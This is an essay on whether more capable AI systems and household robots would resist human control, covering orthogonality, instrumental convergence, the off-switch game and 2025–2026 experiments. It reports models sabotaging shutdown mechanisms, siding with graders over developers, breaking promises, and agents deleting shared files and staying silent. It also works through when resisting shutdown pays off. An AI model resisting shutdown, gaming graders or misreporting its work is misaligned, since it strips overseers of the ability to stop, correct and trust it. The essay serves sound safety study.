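Some philosophers doubt that the orthogonality thesis holds for the kind of intelligence that would make AI dangerous. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, examine an argument that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence. The first premise is that such AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They reply that the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. A system would need general intelligence, like a person's but greater, to get out of human control. They think the orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal.

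A person with general intelligence can step back from a task. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide to let the child win, or stop playing because something more important comes up. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. People who warn about AI suppose that such a program could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a system that can think of these things couldn't also conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. A system that did might change its goal.

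Häggström (2021) argues in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that an agent can judge a new goal only by its present one. Suppose an AI system that wants to maximize paperclips considers protecting ecosystems instead. It would choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which is nearly always the one it already has, even if it understands ethics perfectly well. Similarly, a Go program that measures utility by games won could consider the claim that killing everyone has negative utility and reject it as false, because the killing might not reduce that number.

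Häggström allows some exceptions. For example, a more powerful AI could get the system to change its goal by threatening to destroy every paperclip in reach. He also leaves open whether there are objective moral truths that a sufficiently intelligent system would discover and act on.

The reply is convincing for an agent with one fixed final goal, but less so for a trained neural network, which might not have one. Häggström says it is debatable whether people have final goals, and he thinks this uncertainty is partly why outside forces can influence them so easily. Reflection might change the behavior of a network without a fixed final goal, for better or worse.

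The two sides disagree less about household robots than they seem to. Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence. A robot that can plan a day's cleaning but never questions its instructions has instrumental intelligence in their sense, so both sides agree that its skill does not guarantee good goals. Müller and Cannon also warn that highly capable AI of this kind could do significant damage if people design or use it badly.

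### Training as a source of goals

The weakest premise in Zador and LeCun's argument is that people choose the goals of AI systems. Goals can come from training as well as from evolution or deliberate design. Instead of writing a goal into a robot foundation model, developers choose a procedure that adjusts billions of parameters until the model's behavior scores well. Any tendency that helps the score can survive, whether or not anyone wanted it. Training a robot to do chores doesn't reward it for gaining rank or having offspring, so Zador and LeCun are right that there is no obvious reason for it to produce a drive to dominate. But the same process that produces the skill could also produce other goals that nobody chose.

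How this happens depends on the type of training. Physical Intelligence trained π0.7 mainly by imitation, which rewards a model for matching recorded movements. If imitation worked perfectly, the robot would do whatever the person at the controls would have done. The robot can also learn to stop on request this way if the recordings include interruptions.

In reinforcement learning, the system tries out actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. It aims to maximize the average value of

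r<sub>0</sub> + γr<sub>1</sub> + γ<sup>2</sup>r<sub>2</sub> + …

where r<sub>t</sub> is the reward at step t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Nothing in the formula refers to how a person would do the job. The system may therefore discover better methods than any human demonstrator used, along with methods that no human would approve of.

*The loss of control of AI* (Cohen, 2026), a talk abstract, argues that reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to secure complete control over its reward if it can confidently do so, which would require blocking human control. The possible remedies it lists include imitating humans, making the agent cautious about uncertain outcomes (pessimism), and having it count only immediate rewards (myopia, or a γ near zero). These all appear to make the system less capable, which would tempt developers to abandon them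 to gain skill. But Cohen's argument is about the incentive that the training objective creates, and an agent can learn to earn high rewards without ever pursuing reward itself.

Scores can also matter when a robot learns by imitation. Operators ask π0.7 for attempts of the highest quality, so its behavior depends partly on which attempts in its training data got top ratings.

A reward can be wrong from the start. In 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described an early case, an agent that pursued reward in a boat-racing game at the expense of other measures of success. Even when the reward is correct, a system can keep its skills in a new situation but use them to pursue a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training. This is called goal misgeneralization, and the agent that ignored the moved coin is an example.

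A company might train a robot to clear dinner tables by rewarding it for every dirty dish it puts in the dishwasher. If the training tables only ever have dirty dishes on them, the robot will score the same whether it learns to load dirty dishes or to load whatever is on the table. If it learned the second, then in a family's home it would load the plates and then load a laptop just as skillfully. If the owner put the laptop back on the table, the robot would load it again.

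Nobody chose this goal, and the robot did not inherit it from evolution. The owner's attempts to save the laptop interfere with the goal, so the robot has a motive in the sense used here, but it has no wish to dominate anyone. More dexterity would only help it load more of the family's belongings. It might also try to get past an owner who stood in front of the dishwasher, depending on what else it had learned.

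### When training rewards high scores

Christiano is concerned about a more general goal that training could produce. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. According to Field, Christiano and Hinton described the method as a temporary fix at the Hinton Lectures in November 2026, because it gives a model an incentive to get a high score rather than to help people. They added that AI systems are learning to game the grading as the systems become more complex. Penalties don't reliably solve the problem. In the introduction to Christiano (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the host Rob Wiblin says that models sometimes respond to penalties by cheating more cleverly.

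Christiano believes this could end in a takeover, with AI systems in charge of Earth and people unable to stop them. That conclusion needs many further steps, but there is direct evidence for an early step, that training for skill can make a model more inclined to serve its grader.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied versions of OpenAI's o3 language model saved during a long run of reinforcement learning. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. A model that tries to please its grader behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. To tell them apart, the researchers had to make the model believe that the grader rewarded something other than what the developers intended.

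The researchers trained one copy of the model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to either keep an explicit promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the work.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
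|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. When the documents set the grader against users or OpenAI's leaders, o3 increasingly sided with the grader as training continued. Its behavior changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other authorities, so the model had not simply become more willing to follow any document. The researchers also tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular authority, and it correctly identified that authority.

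These results count against the premise that people choose the goals of AI systems. The tendency to side with the grader grew as a side effect of training for capability, and in the promise task it conflicted with what the model believed OpenAI's leaders wanted.

The experiment doesn't show how a finished product would behave, because developers normally add safety training. The tasks were mostly about coding, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. The documents may also have made honesty more prominent in the model's behavior, whichever preference they assigned to the grader.

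Newer models may have less of this problem, since the latest ones from OpenAI and Anthropic rarely cheat in one set of tests, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. But a model might do well on such tests because it is good at pleasing graders. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.

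### A robot trained only on chores

The o3 results do not apply directly to a robot that has learned only from recordings of people folding laundry and washing dishes. Its training compared its movements with theirs and never let it find out what a grader would reward. Højmark and colleagues count a system as reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader or the reward process and acts on its beliefs about them. A robot with no concept of either could not be reward-seeking in this sense, however well it folded laundry.

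A robot trained by imitation could still learn the wrong goal, because that can happen without reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues cite a program that was supposed to recognize pneumonia in X-rays but instead learned to recognize which hospital had taken them. The robot would probably make a mistake like putting a laptop in the dishwasher, which its owner would notice quickly.

Reinforcement learning on chores would add some risk. If a camera checks whether the living room floor is clear, a robot could earn its reward by pushing toys under the sofa, and it might learn to do so before anyone noticed. But to take control of its reward in the way Cohen describes, it would have to understand where the reward comes from and plan how to secure it. Practice at tidying rooms seems unlikely to teach it to do either.

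But the most capable robots learn from more than chores, and some rely on a general-purpose model to supervise their decisions. That model may have been trained extensively with reinforcement learning on coding and other tasks before anyone connected it to a robot, and it would keep any goals it learned there. Those goals might not affect its behavior in a kitchen. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model may think about graders when a task resembles its training and rely on other habits elsewhere. A model that breaks promises in a coding test might therefore load a dishwasher exactly as its owner asked.

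## Could a robot with a harmless task have reason to resist being stopped?

A robot that loads laptops into a dishwasher has a motive to resist its owner because it learned the wrong goal. A robot that learned exactly the right goal might have one too. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued this in 2016 with the example of a robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee. Russell points out in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* that a machine cannot achieve its purpose "if it is dead", so the coffee robot would have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch. The argument has five premises:

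1. The robot's only goal is to deliver the coffee.
2. It can't deliver the coffee if someone switches it off first.
3. There is some chance that someone will.
4. The robot can do something to lower that chance.
5. The robot does whatever makes delivery most likely.

It follows that the robot will try to keep people from switching it off. This conclusion doesn't require the robot to fear death or want power. Staying on is an instrumental goal, meaning the robot pursues it only because it helps achieve another goal.

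Before the coffee robot, Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, made the argument with a robot that plays chess. In a talk published as Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he predicted that such a robot would resist being turned off unless people designed it very carefully, and that it would also try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. Roboticists often reassure nervous onlookers that they can always unplug a robot, but Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) points out that an unplugged robot can't play chess.

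Playing chess and getting coffee are very different tasks, but both give a robot a reason to stay on. The instrumental convergence thesis generalizes this to say that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same few instrumental goals. Bostrom's list of these includes survival, keeping one's present goals, and acquiring resources. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" and says that a system will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them. Much of the later disagreement is about how easily people could give a system something that contradicts them.

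### The 2019 debate

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a long Facebook argument started by Zador and LeCun's essay, which claimed that machines have no evolved drive to dominate. Russell answered the essay with a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent's actions affect what happens next and earn it rewards. The agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A "human" in the model has some probability, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell said the best solution necessarily includes pressing the button. The model contains no hatred, survival instinct or desire for power, so leaving these out of a machine would not prevent the behavior.

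LeCun replied that this would matter only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines but foolish enough to give them objectives without safeguards. He compared such machines to cars without brakes, which would kill people but which nobody would build. He said designers could add terms to the objective to rule out bad behavior, and add more as they discovered new problems. He expected this to be much easier than controlling people or companies, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, whereas laws only change people's incentives. If the safeguards failed, he said, people could still attack the machine physically or build a second machine specialized in stopping it.

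Russell's best reply used an example from Facebook, LeCun's employer. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier, and Russell answered that it stopped because clicks were the wrong objective. Capable people had therefore put a wrong objective into a system that reached billions of users. LeCun saw nothing remarkable in this, because the company had noticed the side effects and corrected them. But the correction worked because Facebook's software could not prevent engineers from changing it, and the coffee argument gives reason to doubt that this would be true of a more capable machine.

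Zador questioned whether attacking the human would be the best solution. Unless the robot is omnipotent, people might retaliate, or might already have built other robots to protect them. An omnipotent robot would have endless gentler options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Zador compared Russell's solution to answering "find two numbers that add up to 4" with 642 and −638, which is correct but unlikely. This is a strong objection to predicting that the robot would kill someone, but a force field would still stop the owner from turning the robot off. Russell replied that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things people are trying to avoid.

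Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thought the dispute was essentially about whether people can make the objectives they give machines match what they want. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of success, while Russell was not, given what was at stake. Bengio was also concerned about machines becoming more powerful. Weak agents' mistakes do limited, local damage, but a more powerful agent can exploit a badly chosen objective more easily and do more harm, and people have less time to react.

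### How skill changes what the robot does

Pressing the button in Russell's model costs nothing, so the agent presses it however unlikely a shutdown is. Zador's objection is that resistance usually does have a cost. Suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, that there is a 10 percent chance of someone switching it off on the way, and that trying to prevent this costs 0.05 in time and effort. The attempt works with probability q. If it fails, the robot has lost only the effort. The expected values are

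not trying: 0.9

trying: 0.9 + 0.1q − 0.05

Trying is better only if 0.1q is greater than 0.05, so q has to exceed 0.5.

| Chance that resisting works (q) | Value of not trying | Value of trying | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.87 | Leaves the switch alone |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Either |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.94 | Resists |

The robot has the same goal in every row. If it could hold the kitchen door shut against its owner only one time in five, it would have a motive to resist but would expect to do worse by trying, so it would look obedient. With stronger arms and better hands, the same robot would hold the door shut, and its owner would have had no warning, even after watching the clumsy version for a year.

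The risk also rises unevenly with q. If q increases from 0.4 to 0.6, the robot goes from never resisting to always resisting, while an increase from 0.6 to 0.8 only makes its attempts more likely to succeed. The robot decides based on its own estimate of q, so a clumsy robot that overestimated its strength would try to resist and usually fail, though the attempt would at least reveal its motive to its owner.

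Skill can also make resistance less worthwhile. An owner has less reason to switch off a robot that never spills anything. If the robot's skill lowered the chance of a shutdown from 10 to 5 percent, preventing one would raise its expected utility by at most 0.05, and the attempt would reduce it by at least as much. Skill at making coffee and skill at preventing intervention therefore have different effects, although better hands could improve both.

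Small changes to the example reproduce much of the 2019 debate. If people retaliate, as Zador expected, so that a failed attempt always leads to a shutdown, trying is worth q − 0.05, and the robot would have to be more than 95 percent sure of success to try. LeCun's safeguards amount to an additional penalty for interfering with the switch. A penalty of more than 0.05 would deter the robot however skilled it was, because avoiding the shutdown gains it at most 0.1 and trying already takes away 0.05.

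But the penalty has to grow with what the robot would lose by being shut down. If its goal is to deliver coffee on each of the next 100 days, and a shutdown on the first morning would be permanent, avoiding that shutdown gains it up to 10. With the original penalty of 0.05, trying is worthwhile whenever q is above 0.005. A robot with a single errand loses its interest in self-preservation once the coffee arrives, as LeCun had remarked, but a household robot is more likely to have standing orders.

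*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* describes a similar threshold for a takeover. Classic arguments for AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over the world easily. If a takeover would not be easy, a system considering an attempt would face more complicated trade-offs.

### Which robots does the argument apply to?

The coffee argument applies only to a robot that meets four conditions. First, its model of the world must include the off switch and predict that a shutdown would interrupt its task. Second, it must choose between actions by comparing their likely results. Third, it must have at least one available action that makes a shutdown less likely. Fourth, no rule or competing goal can outweigh the benefit of taking that action.

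| Condition | First Roomba | Robot directed by a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Represents the off switch | No | Probably, since language models have read about off switches |
| Compares the results of actions | No, it only reacts to its bumper | Its planning model can |
| Has an action that prevents shutdown | Only by luck, such as getting stuck under a sofa | Often, such as closing a door or moving away |
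| Has no overriding rule or goal | No rule, but also no goal to override | Depends on its training and design |

The Roomba fails the first two conditions, and giving it better brushes wouldn't change that. A robot foundation model that only imitates recordings would probably fail the second. LeCun made this point about the AI systems of 2019, saying that developers trained them in advance to optimize an objective and that the systems then carried out the task without regard to that objective, unable to depart from it spontaneously. Connecting an imitation-trained robot to a general-purpose model that plans its work could supply what it lacks without making its hands more skillful.

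It is harder to judge whether such a robot would have an overriding rule. *Fetch The Coffee!*, an essay written in response to the 2019 debate, contrasts two machines. The "Javan Roomba" is a cup holder on wheels, with nearly every detail of the job programmed in. The "Promethean Servant" can carry out requests that nobody trained it for, so it has to work out whose coffee the speaker means, how much to bring, and that it shouldn't freeze the coffee to avoid spills. It would be strange for a machine that got all this right to count a delivery that killed someone as a success. General intelligence might therefore provide at least some safeguards that nobody has to program separately.

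Commenters on the essay replied that the Servant's real goal would be something like satisfying requests, and that its good sense about coffee would reveal little about how it pursued that goal. They also noted that before turning on the Javan Roomba, people can consider everything it might do, but they can't do this for a robot that can devise its own actions. The essay is persuasive about blunders that come from misunderstanding a request, such as frozen coffee, but less so about resistance, because a robot can understand that its owner wants it to stop and still carry on.

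### The off-switch game

Russell's solution is to make the robot unsure of what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, models this idea as a game between a robot and a human. The robot is trying to do what is best for the human but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

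Suppose the robot is thinking of clearing the kitchen table. There is a 0.9 probability that its owner would like this, which makes it worth +1. There is a 0.1 probability that the papers on the table are in a careful order, in which case clearing them away is worth −2. If the owner always makes the right decision, the robot's options are worth

acting immediately: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7

switching itself off: 0

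proposing and waiting: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

Waiting is best because the owner will stop the robot if and only if clearing the table would be a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the human is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The robot keeps its off switch working because the owner's decision is useful information.

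This reasoning fails if the robot treats a shutdown as a random event. If shutdowns happened at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 0.35, and the robot would do better to act immediately.

The robot may also bypass its owner when the owner makes mistakes. If the owner stops every bad action but also wrongly stops 30 percent of the good ones, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which is less than the 0.7 from bypassing the owner, so the robot does not wait. With these numbers, it will bypass the owner whenever the owner wrongly stops more than about 22 percent of good actions. Sometimes people would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

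As a robot gets better at predicting what its owner wants, it will tolerate fewer mistakes by the owner. If it is 99 percent sure that the owner would like a clear table, acting immediately is worth 0.97 and waiting for a reliable owner is worth 0.99. An owner who wrongly stopped 3 percent of good actions would then give the robot a reason to act without permission. Overruling the owner benefits the owner on average if the robot's confidence is justified, but if the robot is overconfident, the owner has lost the chance to correct it. Either way, the robot acts against human control while trying to help.

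Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want can't choose anything useful to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that adding uncertainty reduces a robot's usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. They concluded that as an AI system's decisions become more complex, it will probably be harder to give the system an incentive to accept oversight. This is discouraging for general-purpose robots, which people buy because they can do many things. The game also models a robot that is trying to do what is best for its owner, and a real robot's training may not have given it that aim.

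### Is resistance a general rule?

Some writers on AI risk use instrumental convergence to predict that advanced AI systems with almost any goal will seek power, possibly enough to take over. Several philosophers have objected that the examples don't support such a broad prediction.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what it would be rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help Gallow do many things, but Gallow is not pursuing it, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, a robot that has to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible would only delay itself by stopping to gather resources. For the coffee robot, staying on is equally useful whether q is 0.2 or 0.9, but resisting shutdown is rational only when q is 0.9.

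Gallow then considers what a perfectly rational agent would do if an observer knew nothing about its desires. The model gives each possible outcome a random value, with no outcome favored in advance. Between any two actions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. But when there are more options or a series of decisions, it tends to favor actions that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, or allow more choices later. For example, suppose there are ten prizes, and the agent can either take today's prize and end the game or wait for a different one tomorrow. Today's prize will be its favorite only one time in ten, so it will usually wait.

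An agent that is biased toward keeping its choices open won't necessarily try to stay alive, even though a shutdown would end its choices. In Gallow's example, an agent can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. Each time it survives, it gets the same choice again. Playing opens up more possible choices, so the agent is biased toward it. Gallow later discussed plans to seek power and said that an agent is biased toward them because there are more of them to choose from, but biased against them because they leave more to chance, and that it was unclear which bias would be stronger.

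The tendency to preserve desires is the most relevant to human control. Gallow accepts that such an agent may be unlikely to let people shut it down in order to change what it wants. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, adds that pursuing something is different from pursuing it regardless of the harm. Thorstad works for a salary, for example, but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no chance of being caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law matter too. An argument that predicts catastrophe must therefore show that AI systems would pursue power even if that meant permanently disempowering humanity, not just that power would be useful to them and they would try to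 get some. Like Müller and Cannon, Thorstad objects to arguments that assume a "wise fool", an AI system clever enough to defeat humanity but unable to respond to the reasons against doing so.

Thorstad also criticizes a 2021 mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which suggests that agents with most reward functions will avoid shutdown. Put simply, the result depends on counting states. If an agent could end up in any of ten states, including "off", random rewards will make "off" the best state only one time in ten. Thorstad replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has 90 states and there are nine others, the same counting implies that the agent will choose Dreamland about 91 percent of the time. Either a sophisticated agent would not be steered this way,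 in which case counting states is a poor guide to its behavior, or it would be, and developers have an easy way to make it harmless.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that whether an action helps with a goal depends on the alternative. Eating people will serve almost any goal a man has better than eating poison, but this is no reason to fear him unless those are his only two options. Similarly, acquiring enormous resources may serve most goals better than acquiring none, but not better than acquiring a moderate amount. A person who wants a stick of gum is just as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

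The philosophers who defend the thesis do so cautiously. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalizes the idea and finds "at least an element of truth" in it. But he thinks it may not help much with prediction, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree that an AI system might want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity, just as a state can seek power without wiping out all its rivals. They think the exact strength of the argument is still under investigation. Thorstad (2026) extends the criticism in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, which reviews the leading defenses of the thesis and concludes that none establishes a version strong enough to support the argument that AI will disempower humanity by seeking power.

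These objections weaken predictions of a takeover more than they weaken the coffee argument. The coffee argument needs to hold only for the goals that people actually give robots, not for goals chosen at random. People buy robots to do chores, and a robot has to be on to do nearly any chore. Sharadin's question about alternatives also has a clear answer when an owner reaches for the off switch, because the robot can either allow the shutdown or try to prevent it.

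Thorstad's point about competing values still applies, since developers can train a robot to give obedience more weight than fetching coffee. Researchers need experiments to find out whether developers have succeeded, such as trying to shut a model down in the middle of a task. Gallow likewise concludes that people can't easily identify the dangers of AI "from the armchair" and calls for more empirical work on what desires AI systems are likely to have, if they have any.

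## Do more capable AI systems behave worse in tests?

To learn whether physical skill makes a robot more likely to resist its owner, researchers would have to change the skill and keep everything else the same. They could pair the same planning model with two different movement models, one that finishes half of its household tasks and one that finishes nine out of ten. The kitchen, the instructions and the person who interrupts the robot would stay the same. Some robots already combine a general-purpose planner with a separate model that produces the movements, so the swap should be practical.

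The researchers would have to count attempts to resist separately from successes, because better hands might only make the same number of attempts succeed more often. If the planner made more attempts, it would be responding to its better odds of success, as the coffee robot does. The planner would first need some practice with each pair of hands to learn those odds.

Such an experiment would need about 700 trials with each pair of hands to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in attempts from 10 to 15 percent. Running that many is easy in a simulator but very slow on a real robot, because someone has to reset the kitchen after each trial.

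This design would still miss any effect of learning the skill. To measure that effect, researchers could give one model the same shutdown test before and after training it on chores. The comparison of early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 also tested a model before and after further training, but o3 was learning general capabilities rather than chores.

Three groups have run related tests, but none varied physical skill, so the tests give only indirect evidence about its effect. Palisade Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, and Google DeepMind varied a model's instructions and surroundings. The safety startup Gray Swan compared different models.

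### Resistance and unclear instructions

In a 2026 test described in Palisade Research's *Technical Report*, a language model controlling a robot dog on patrol resisted being shut down in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. With only ten physical trials, the true rate on the robot could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, by the method used to give a range for the humanoid scores. The same method gives about 42 to 62 percent for the simulation. The ranges overlap, so the figures don't show that a real body made the model more or less likely to resist. When Palisade Research explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown, it resisted less often in simulation but still did so in some trials.

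Palisade's researchers had already found the same behavior in models without bodies. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 language models. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. The rates varied greatly, and some models interfered in up to 97 percent of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. The models were consistently less likely to obey that instruction in the system prompt than in a user's message, although developers normally put standing rules in the system prompt, a block of text that comes before the user's messages.

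Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* uses a similar setup to examine why this happens. The model had to solve a series of math problems and submit all its answers at the end. When it asked for the third problem, it learned that asking for the next one would shut it down. If it allowed the shutdown, it could not submit its answers. The researchers ran about 1,000 episodes of each version of the setup with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

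| Version of the test | Episodes in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Model warned of a possible shutdown and told to comply | 84% |
| Model told that allowing the shutdown comes before all other instructions | 100% |
| Same, and model told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| No clarification, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

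The 7 percent is less bad than it looks because Google DeepMind counted anything except immediately asking for the next problem as a failure to comply, including trying to save work first. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so its percentages and Google DeepMind's are not comparable.

In the second version, whenever the model did not comply, its written reasoning mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. The model stopped resisting once the instructions specified which command took priority. The same wording also worked on o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, in more than 500 episodes each. Google DeepMind concluded that the models had received ambiguous instructions, and that the results suggested a risk of accidents more than a model pursuing its own goals.

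Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, with less success. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own test, it worked less well than DeepMind's wording, so at least part of the disagreement comes from the wording. Even if a system never fails in a thousand episodes, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent. If 100,000 households each interrupted a robot once a day, that rate would mean 300 failures a day.

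The models may also have treated the situation as a possible test. When Gemini did not comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle in 33 percent of episodes in the first version and 89 percent in the second. A model that treats a shutdown message as an obstacle it is meant to get around may behave differently when a real owner wants it to stop.

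Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes wider doubts about such tests. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute criticized many of them for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions, and compared them with 1970s studies in which researchers read too much into chimpanzees' signing. Researchers who run the tests reply that an extreme scenario can show what a model is able to do, even if it doesn't prove that the model would do it in ordinary use. Much of the criticism doesn't apply to Google DeepMind's experiment, because it has a stated hypothesis about ambiguity and a control in which the task and the shutdown don't conflict.

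### A misunderstanding or a trade-off?

If Google DeepMind is right, the model resisted in this test mostly because it did not know which of the user's two instructions to put first. A model that was better at working out what people mean would make this mistake less often, so that skill would lower the risk. Practice at a physical task such as folding laundry would presumably make no difference.

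A commenter on Google DeepMind's post interpreted the same numbers differently. In this view, the models recognize that staying on would help them finish their tasks, but for now they give priority to explicit instructions. Clearer wording would then override the motive to stay on without removing it. That protection would be fragile, because nobody can write an instruction against every unwanted action that might help complete a task. The commenter expected such reasoning to influence models more as developers train them on longer tasks.

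One of the researchers replied that the results require only that the model recognize that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing its particular task. The researcher no longer considered the experiment evidence that models acquire a general tendency to preserve themselves through training, though the experiment doesn't rule that out. The commenter answered that no separate tendency is necessary, since a model that thinks harder will notice that staying on helps with many tasks.

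The coffee argument depends only on the narrow kind of reasoning. Gemini had a motive to resist on either reading, because the shutdown would have kept it from submitting its answers. The experiment is evidence against a desire to survive for its own sake, which Russell's coffee robot never had. All three models complied every time when the shutdown came after they had finished their work, as that robot would.

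An experiment that varied the importance of the task could help to separate the two readings. Google DeepMind raised the stakes for the model by threatening to wipe it, but did not make the math problems any more important. If resistance comes from confusion about priorities, it should depend on how clear the instructions are and hardly at all on how important the task is. If the model is weighing the task against the instruction, an important enough task should bring back some resistance even when the wording is clear.

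If a robot resists being stopped only because it is confused, its owner can prevent this by making clear that "stop" overrides everything else, however strong the robot is. If it resists because it weighs obedience against other goals, greater physical skill could make it more likely to resist, as in the coffee example.

Clear priorities are also harder to set in a home than in a math test. One parent might tell the robot to finish the kitchen by six while the other tells it to leave the room, and a child might shout "stop" as part of a game. Google DeepMind acknowledges that users and developers can't easily specify what a model should do in every situation, and that small differences in wording can change its behavior in surprising ways.

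### Do the strongest models cheat the most?

Cheating is easier to test across many models than resistance to shutdown, and hidden cheating can also be a way of evading control. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents take such shortcuts. Each model faced 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

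| Model | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models, which anyone can download | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The strongest models mostly had some of the lowest cheating rates, the opposite of what we would expect if general capability made models cheat. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1 percent with Opus 5 to 4.1 percent with Opus 5.5. At least two models with low cheating rates were also relatively good at controlling robots: GPT-6.2 Astra had the best score in the simulated humanoid test, and Claude Fable 5.2 finished the most workflows in *Robots' Last Exam*.

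The small differences could be due to chance. Faisal gives a plausible range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5, so its true rate could be close to GPT-6.2 Astra's. But chance can't explain the gap between 4.1 and 62.8 percent.

The cause is much harder to identify, because models from different companies differ in their training data, safety training and much else besides capability. Capability training could make models more inclined to cheat, and the strongest models could still cheat least if safety training reduced cheating by more. The o3 experiment gives some support to the first part of that explanation, since reward-seeking grew during capability training. The table therefore shows that a highly capable model can cheat rarely, but not that capability makes a model honest.

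Skill may also affect cheating more directly. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, a test from the Center for AI Safety, whose researchers first noticed cheating while giving agents freelance jobs. An agent that had to produce a 3D rendering, for example, might fake one with an image generator. An agent that could make the rendering easily would have less reason to fake it. Likewise, a robot that can't fold a fitted sheet might stuff it into a drawer where the owner won't see it, but it would have no reason to do so if its hands were good enough to fold the sheet.

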